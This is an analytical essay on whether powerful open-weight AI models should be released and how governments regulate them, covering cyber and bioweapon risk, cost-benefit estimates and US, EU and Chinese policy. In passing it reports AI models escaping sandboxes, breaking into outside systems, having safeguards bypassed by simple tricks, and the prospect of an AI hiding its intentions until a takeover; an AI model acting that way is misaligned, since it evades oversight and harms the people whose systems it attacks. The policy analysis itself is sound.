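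The weakness in Alexander's argument is that closed developers can't stay six months ahead if they pause to make their AI controllable. In Bostrom's example, a team needs six months to do this after finishing its AI. If open developers are three months behind, they will have an equally capable AI halfway through that work, and anyone will be able to download it. Alexander avoids this problem by assuming that the closed AIs are already aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue their developers' goals. If aligning them takes up that time, the lead may run out before they can help.

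Cybersecurity offers the clearest real example of a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that the defenders used the interval to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They also report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

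So defenders can do a great deal in five months, but users still have to install the fixes. Epoch AI later gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. These defenders were also facing human criminals, whereas an AI trying to take over might attack the defenders' preparations too.

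### Do small disasters give enough warning?

Alexander also expects misuse to cause small disasters before large ones, so he would wait before asking for new laws. He thinks criminals will use AI to rob companies long before they can use it to bring down the internet. He also thinks AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the median number of deaths in past attacks by terrorists and other private groups is zero. He expects the first few deaths from an AI-assisted attack to frighten governments into acting.

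Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack might come before any small one. He thinks AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that if it doesn't, the hacking will be enough to get people's attention.

But it can be hard to agree on what a warning means, as happened in the autumn of 2026. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo 3, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. Then came a flood of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", and news that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous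 about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He still expects an expensive period of repair rather than a collapse.

Nobody has shown how much open models contributed to Black October. Critics of open models can still call it the first small disaster, and supporters can reply that the internet still works.

Alexander makes an exception for loss of control. He says it would be foolish to wait for a small takeover attempt, because a very intelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning. A rise in credit card theft gives us almost no evidence about whether such an AI exists.

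Weaker models might still misbehave in ways that people notice. Outsiders who use an open model recklessly may provoke behaviour that the company's own staff never see, and the public can learn from it before a stronger model does the same thing more skilfully. Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox in August 2026 was one such warning. But OpenAI's closed models were behind the more famous one, the break-in at Hugging Face, so warnings don't require open weights. And because open models trail the best closed ones, a fault that outsiders find in an open model may already exist in a stronger closed one.

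### Greenblatt's argument for accepting the deaths

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, argued in June 2025 that open models could be deadly and still worth having. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, and in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, he asked whether it would be bad if open models became able to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

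Greenblatt estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models had this ability and good safeguards prevented most misuse. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 expected deaths, so the other 70,000 must come from a higher chance, deadlier pandemics or a wave of copycat attacks.

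Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain. A commenter calculated that epidemics between 1900 and 2023 killed an average of 2.36 million people a year, adjusted to today's population, so 100,000 more deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates based on expert surveys, but didn't think they were public yet.

He valued the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the economic benefits of open weights were that large. If those were the only benefits, he would have considered release harmful.

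But he also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models could lower that chance by letting researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal activity, and by making more people aware of what AI can do. They could raise it by helping outsiders build more capable AI, although they might slow AI progress by cutting into the leading companies' profits. He thought the overall reduction in risk probably outweighed the deaths, but said he couldn't fully justify this because it depended on difficult quantitative questions.

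Greenblatt would not campaign for or against open releases. He sees them as accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks people campaigning for them could achieve more elsewhere. But he also thinks open releases probably reduce the larger danger, and that fighting the many supporters of open models would have serious downsides. He also rejects opposing fairly safe releases now to set a precedent for opposing dangerous ones later.

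But he does want people to press companies to keep their safety promises and test their models honestly. He thinks any company that publishes such a model should at least filter virology out of its training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and should lobby for better screening of DNA orders. He would still call the release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

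His conclusion depends on AI companies giving outside safety researchers poor access to closed models. If that access improved, he says, open weights would bring much less benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given a few outside evaluators more access, but a university laboratory still can't retrain Claude however it likes.

Greenblatt would probably oppose releasing a model that could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or that could survive and spread on its own. He is less sure about a model that could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing it would probably be bad too.

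The best closed models may already be near the first of these limits. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI taking over AI research. If open models are three to seven months behind, one could reach that level between mid-October 2026 and mid-February 2027. Anthropic's threshold may not match Greenblatt's, and open models may take longer to catch up in research than in other skills. Even so, someone who accepted his argument in 2025 would need to check whether it still applies to the next big release.

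### The break-even point

Greenblatt doesn't say how much open models would reduce the risk of takeover, but we can calculate the reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths from a year of open release. That is 0.00125% of the about eight billion people alive, so release would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000. If we treat Greenblatt's 30% chance of takeover as a chance of extinction, release would have to remove only 1/24,000 of that risk.

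The break-even point stays tiny if we change the assumptions. If a takeover killed two-thirds of humanity instead of everyone, release would have to reduce the risk by about 0.0019 percentage points. If the weapons danger lasted five years before better defences ended it, the deaths would rise to 500,000 and the break-even point to 0.00625 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower the break-even point. Some people will think it wrong to sacrifice 100,000 people for a statistical benefit to everyone, and we can't answer that objection with a calculation.

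Such a low bar seems to favour release. But the same arithmetic condemns release if it makes extinction more likely.

| Effect of release on the chance of extinction | Expected deaths from this effect | Total, including 100,000 from biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 points | 8 million fewer | 7.9 million fewer |
| Falls by 0.00125 points | 100,000 fewer | No change |
| None | None | 100,000 more |
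| Rises by 0.00125 points | 100,000 more | 200,000 more |
| Rises by 0.1 points | 8 million more | 8.1 million more |

Someone could accept everything Greenblatt says about biological weapons, disagree with him only about whether open models speed up a dangerous race, and conclude that release would be a disaster. If release changes the chance of extinction by as much as 0.1 points, whether it raises or lowers that chance matters far more than whether biological weapons would kill 10,000 people a year or a million.

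### What evidence could show the direction?

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 80,000 in the chance of extinction, but people could study the separate effects that would raise or lower it.

To see how much open releases help safety research, researchers could check whether the leading companies use methods that outsiders developed on open weights, and how recent those weights had to be. If old weights like those used to build AuditBench are still good enough for developing such methods, publishing the newest model adds little to safety research.

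The best evidence about the race would be in the companies' schedules. If companies cut their safety tests short after a strong open release, Bostrom's fear would look justified. But they might do the same after a closed competitor launches a product, so investigators would have to compare the two cases. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could look for this if the companies let them see the records.

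Before release, developers could also test in a sealed environment whether a model can earn money, rent computers and keep copies of itself running without help. If it can't, the main danger from released copies, which nobody can recall, is what people might do with them. Fine-tuning could change the result, so the testers would have to test fine-tuned versions too.

It would be harder to tell whether open models make the public more careful. Researchers could check whether governments and companies spend more on safety after an incident with an open model, but they would also have to judge whether a closed model would soon have caused the same alarm.

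A closed developer could test Greenblatt's main claim about research by letting a few dozen outside scientists retrain and examine its best model on its own computers and publish whatever they find. If they learned about as much as scientists who had downloaded a similar model, most of the research benefit would be available without releasing the weights.

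## How should governments treat the release of powerful open models?

Governments have to set rules for open models before anyone has run most of the tests that could show whether a release makes extinction more or less likely. At the end of 2026, companies in the United States and the European Union don't need a licence to publish a model's weights, though some have to test the model or explain their safety measures. American politicians have argued more about who made an open model than about what it can do.

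### What the law requires

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights for President Biden and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. President Trump revoked the order that had called for the study in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open models.

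*The open weight paradox* points out that Biden's last export rule, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule that May. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let foreigners use Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American export law has long exempted most published software, so a company could face stricter rules for selling access to a guarded model than for publishing its weights.

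The White House's new vetting scheme has a similar gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that developers are supposed to let the government test the hacking abilities of the most capable closed American models before release, but open models are exempt. The scheme is voluntary and follows an executive order of 2 June. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models may face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

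California's and New York's AI safety laws don't exempt open models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. If they also have over $500 million in annual revenue, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

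Under both laws, a large company has the same duties whether it publishes a model or sells access to it. Neither law stops a company from publishing a model that it has honestly described as dangerous. An earlier version of the New York bill would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but legislators removed that clause. Incident reports will also be less useful for open models, because a developer that can't see how people use its model may never hear about an incident.

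The EU's AI Act exempts most open models from some of its rules, but not the most powerful ones. It generally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and customers. Open-source developers don't have to, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. They must then also test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

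The European Commission can fine developers that break these rules and order them to withdraw a model, though withdrawal would do little about copies people have already downloaded. The code of practice that accompanies the Act notes that open models are hard to monitor. Under the code, their developers should concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users, as Özcan and colleagues explain.

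The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which may decide whether a law covers the best open models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so we can estimate how much text it would take to reach each threshold:

- **European Union:** 10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = about 16 trillion tokens.
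- **California:** 10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = about 160 trillion tokens.

Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 has therefore probably crossed the European threshold, but it may well be below the Californian one, unless Moonshot used far more text or a great deal of reinforcement learning. If K3 is below the Californian threshold, the state's law does not cover one of the most capable open models in the world. Even if the law did cover K3, it is unclear how California would enforce it against a company in Beijing.

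### Washington's plans for Chinese models

When K3 appeared in July 2026, American officials were considering ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. They discussed cybersecurity warnings, pressure from regulators and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed companies.

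Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so by mid-October.

The list mainly restricts what people may supply to a company, so it is a poor tool for controlling free downloads of the company's models. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list when it published its GLM models, and Hugging Face used one of them to investigate the July break-in. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says that a listing would effectively stop Americans from using a company's technology without a licence, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise.

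Members of Congress have concentrated on what the government buys and uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, as well as models fine-tuned or distilled from theirs. Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

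On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

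*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says they also asked whether American companies had any choice besides expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

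These measures could protect the American government from hidden faults and from depending on a rival, but they would do much less about misuse. The chairmen's own example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American purchasing rule would not have stopped that attacker.

Brookings argues that a wider ban would also weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares it with the American tariffs that keep out cheap Chinese electric cars. An essay on the legal website Just Security argues that restricting American open models might simply send foreign users to Chinese ones, because most governments and universities can't afford to build their own.

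China may itself restrict the release of powerful open models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source" but also to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate the free release of ever stronger hacking tools with removable safeguards. If China stopped these releases, the gap between open and closed models would probably grow, whatever Congress did.

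### Amodei's three measures

In a post for Anthropic answering the July letter, Dario Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures.

The first proposal is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. Amodei's main aim is to keep the Chinese government from building stronger AI than America's. But the measure would also slow the training of Chinese open models, which American law can't otherwise restrict. Unlike most of the proposals, it doesn't need China's consent.

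It may also be less effective than Amodei hopes. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and have serious side effects. K3 came close to the best American models despite years of controls on chips. Amodei can reply that it did so because of smuggling and distillation, and that Chinese models would be even better without the controls.

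His second measure, action against industrial-scale distillation, is therefore important to the first. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would normally allow. Others think he exaggerates. Uren quotes Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, as doubting that distillation can explain K3's performance.

We may soon have better evidence of how much distillation matters. In October, Anthropic announced new defences, including limits on suspicious accounts and a system for detecting bulk copying. According to Zhou, the company said these had cut the amount of its models' reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as Amodei thinks, and other American companies adopt similar defences, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If they keep pace, distillation was probably less important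 than he thinks.

His third measure is the most relevant to existential risk. He wants the law to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Kahn reports that David Sacks objects that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same rules. The exemption Amodei wants for weaker models would shorten the queues. Getting China to participate is harder, and Amodei agrees that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on a narrow issue such as biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

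Amodei doesn't say in his post what should happen to a model that fails testing. For a closed model the remedy can be fairly mild, since the company can add filters and try again. An open-weight developer would have to either keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability from them, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Amodei as drawing "a narrow line" between opposing bans and wanting tougher controls on the most powerful systems. If many strong models fail, mandatory testing with real consequences will in practice ban many open releases, even without a formal ban on open models.

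### Comparing the options

Governments have at least six options, and could combine several of them.

| Option | Main danger it addresses | Who could enforce it | Effect on weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Concentration of power | No enforcement needed | None |
| Ban on using certain models | Hidden faults and dependence on a foreign supplier | Purchasing agencies and courts | Law-abiding users avoid them, but attackers don't |
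| Limit on the abilities of published models | Misuse and, with the right tests, loss of control | A regulator | None unless other countries agree |
| Mandatory testing | Misuse and loss of control | A regulator or approved testers | Could be a condition of hosting or selling them |
| Tiered release | Misuse, while allowing some research | Developers, with a regulator checking | None unless foreign developers join in |
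| Disclosure period | Attacks that society can prepare for | A regulator | None unless foreign developers give notice |

The options in the last four rows depend on one another. A government has to test a model for dangerous abilities before it can enforce a limit on them, assign the model to a tier, or decide what society should prepare for. Counting the calculations used in training is easier, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

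The tests also have to suit open models. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, so testers should first remove its refusals and retrain it to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure what it can do. Some people argue that testing open models is pointless for this reason, but that is a good objection only to testing the safeguards.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks mandatory reviews are useless unless the government also bans models that fail them (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). He thinks such a ban could be enforced, contrary to the usual objection, because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He thinks a ban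 would push dangerous models underground, where they would be as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards.

This would work best for the largest models, such as K3, because most people have to rent the hardware for them from a company that might notice. It would work much less well for a small model distilled from K3, which might run on a desktop computer. The comparison to stolen credit cards also slightly weakens the case, since criminals find them easily. A ban that stops 99% of people from getting a model could prevent a lot of fraud, but the remaining 1% may include the people most determined to start a pandemic.

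MacCarthy admits that servers and companies outside American jurisdiction are the main problem, and says the solution is cooperation, especially with China. He would require every model to comply with American safety rules before it could enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. He thinks the current exemption for open models gives up that leverage.

American courts might also limit what the government can do. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but that any licensing system should protect free speech anyway. If the courts decide that weights are speech, the government would probably find it easier to defend a ban on one model that failed a specific test than a ban on open models in general.

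Another Just Security essay reaches a similar conclusion about export controls. To comply, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. The essay recommends deciding model by model.

### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it, much as vetted scientists can get sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sealed environment without obtaining the weights.

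The sealed environment is safer than vetted downloads, because one dishonest or careless researcher can leak a downloaded file, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model. But the sealed environment also gives its host some control over what researchers can do. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. People who fear concentrated power will find that hard to accept unless someone other than the developer decides which models are too dangerous.

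A disclosure period would make a developer wait to release a powerful model until society was ready for it. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks proposed this in *Thoughts on open source AI*, based on a practice among cryptographers. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file, it announced the weakness but held back the details for 90 days so that people could switch to another method.

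In Marks's version, evaluators would first look for serious new harms that a model could enable, using fine-tuning and the best closed models. They would report their findings, and the developer and others would fix the weaknesses. If the model could write very convincing scam emails, for example, somebody would have to provide a free tool that reliably detected them. If it could tell a beginner which companies sell DNA without screening orders, those companies would have to start screening or close. The developer could publish the weights once society could withstand the harms, and could never publish them if nobody found a defence.

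Marks likes the proposal because people who disagree about the future can accept it. The developer publishes the model if it is harmless and the evaluators find nothing, but keeps the weights private if it is very dangerous. He said he only about half endorsed the plan, though. His biggest worry is that a few evaluators will miss something that millions of users later find. A published model might also become dangerous when somebody combines it with a better closed model built after the tests.

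One commenter argued that the plan would amount to a ban, because the list of possible harms is endless and small developers couldn't afford to check them all. Marks replied that he would apply it only to models above some level of computing power. The commenter also pointed out that nobody else has much reason to hurry. A software company repairs a flaw quickly because the details will soon be public, but under Marks's plan a DNA company could delay a release forever by doing nothing. He suggested fining companies that acted too slowly.

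A fixed deadline would solve that problem and make it harder for a competitor to block a release through lobbying. But it would allow a model to be released before there was a defence against the harm it could cause, which could be disastrous if that harm was a pandemic. A sensible compromise might be to use deadlines for hacking risks, since defenders can often patch software within months, and to require a defence before release for biological risks.

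In a sense, a disclosure period already exists, because the best open models arrive a few months after closed models with similar abilities. Governments could make better use of this time by requiring developers of closed models to report dangerous abilities as soon as they find them. Defenders would then have some warning even if the next open model came from a country that hadn't agreed to these rules.

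### Should governments wait for a disaster?

Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and would not campaign to restrict them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people who fear AI should save their political effort for dangers that will come without warning. In his view, the public hates paying to prevent disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once they begin. His examples include the September 11 attacks and Covid.

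Demanding action in advance therefore makes sense only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks an AI takeover meets that test but hacking and bioterrorism probably don't. Open models have many sincere supporters, so he expects a campaign against the models to use up all of the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. He would rather publish an honest prediction, leave governments to react when the harm starts, and give open models a chance to prove him wrong.

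His argument has a gap, because a government reacting to an attack can't take back weights that have already been released. Suppose a group spends a year preparing an attack with one of today's open models. If open models keep improving at the rate Mozilla measured, by the time the group attacks, anyone will be able to download models that handle tasks more than eight times as long as today's can. A ban passed the day after the attack would apply only to later models.

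Alexander expects AI to help bioterrorists a little before it helps them a lot. Even if that happens, the first attack is a useful warning only if it comes before developers publish the much more dangerous model. Attackers need time to learn and prepare, so a model may first cause harm long after its release. Özcan and colleagues also warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

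Governments may also react less strongly than Alexander expects. After the Hugging Face break-in, the White House went ahead with a voluntary scheme that left out open models. Closed models caused that incident, so it isn't a fair test of how governments would react to an attack that used an open one. But the attacker in the South Korean bank breaches reportedly did use an open model, and the House chairmen responded with proposals mostly about which models Americans should use. Alexander could reasonably reply that nobody died and the victims were abroad.

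His political argument is stronger. If an early ban would fail anyway, people who want one lose little by waiting. But governments could prepare in ways that supporters of open models have less reason to oppose, such as screening DNA orders and paying for a competent testing institute. They could also decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and who would have the power to impose it. A government that did this could act within days of the first attack instead of spending a year writing a law.

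### Does precaution treat open developers unfairly?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments and companies are already too cautious. The guest essay appeared that August, after OpenAI had published gpt-oss but kept its stronger GPT-5 closed, and Meta had suggested it might do something similar. It warns that if the best models are always closed, everyone else will have to rent essential tools from a few companies, in a kind of "digital feudalism".

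It argues that rules can favour closed models without mentioning open ones. A law might make developers liable when other people modify or misuse their models, or require them to control who has access. A closed developer can comply by monitoring its customers, but an open developer gives up that control on release. Many proposals also exempt small models, which creates a "regulatory cliff" where an open developer is exempt until its model crosses some threshold, and then faces unclear duties that it may be unable to meet.

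The essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce more cheaply. Others besides developers can help prevent harm. For example, banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories can control dangerous materials.

The rules burden open developers more, but that isn't necessarily unfair. Closed developers can comply more easily because they can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model, which is what the rules are meant to achieve. The essay itself says that an open model is more vulnerable to misuse than an equivalent closed one, all else being equal. A rule requiring the same level of safety from everyone would still be harder on developers with fewer ways to provide it. It would be unfair, however, for regulators to require a particular method, such as monitoring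 customers, when an open developer had made its model equally safe by removing dangerous knowledge.

MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting a model from the tests just because publishing its weights will let more people run and change it. MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would be untested under such an exemption.

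The essay's demand for strong evidence is also hard to meet when a mistake is permanent. With most products, regulators can allow sales, look for injuries and order a recall. The essay said in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". A year later, Anthropic was treating its models as able to help produce existing biological weapons, and Z.AI had published a model that could build complete cyberattacks. Anyone who had approved all future releases based on the 2025 evidence would have been wrong about at least the hacking.

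The US federal government has since moved in the essay's direction by vetting closed models and exempting open ones. The essay is less opposed to regulation than its title suggests. It allows for a law, if necessary, requiring leading developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a government institute and explain their decision to publish. This is close to Amodei's third measure. The main difference is that when the evidence is uncertain, the essay's proposal would let the developer publish, while Amodei wants tests to settle the question first.

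### What a pause on superintelligence would do

Some people want to stop all companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. A public statement in October 2025 called for prohibiting this until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement doesn't mention open weights. Alexander notes that a few safety organisations have proposed policies that open models couldn't survive, but describe this as collateral damage. He thinks safety advocates can support such policies if the policies are good for other reasons, as long as the advocates admit the damage.

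A pause is hard to enforce without harming open-source AI, because it has to control who can train powerful models. If a company released a model just below the forbidden level, other people could train it further on their own computers until it passed that level. A government enforcing the pause would therefore want to stop the release of models well below the level, or inspect every computer powerful enough to improve them.

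A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, shows how far this could go. The version it published in November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10^24 calculations and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. By the rule of thumb above, K3 would have reached that training limit after 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Moonshot used for K2. Running K3 would take about 20 H100s, so people who already had its weights could legally run it only in a monitored facility.

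A looser pause could have the opposite effect. Suppose governments stopped companies from building anything stronger than today's best closed models, but let other developers, including open ones, continue up to that level. Open developers are only a few months behind, so within a year they might catch up and make AI of that level available to everyone. Defenders would then lose the time to prepare that closed developers' lead now gives them.

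If governments also held back open releases, the effect would depend on how long the pause lasted and what people did with the time. Models would stop improving while vaccines, software and safety research kept getting better, so a model too dangerous to publish at the start might be safe to publish later. But governments would control the monitored data centres throughout, and people who fear concentrated power would want to know who could make governments give up that control.
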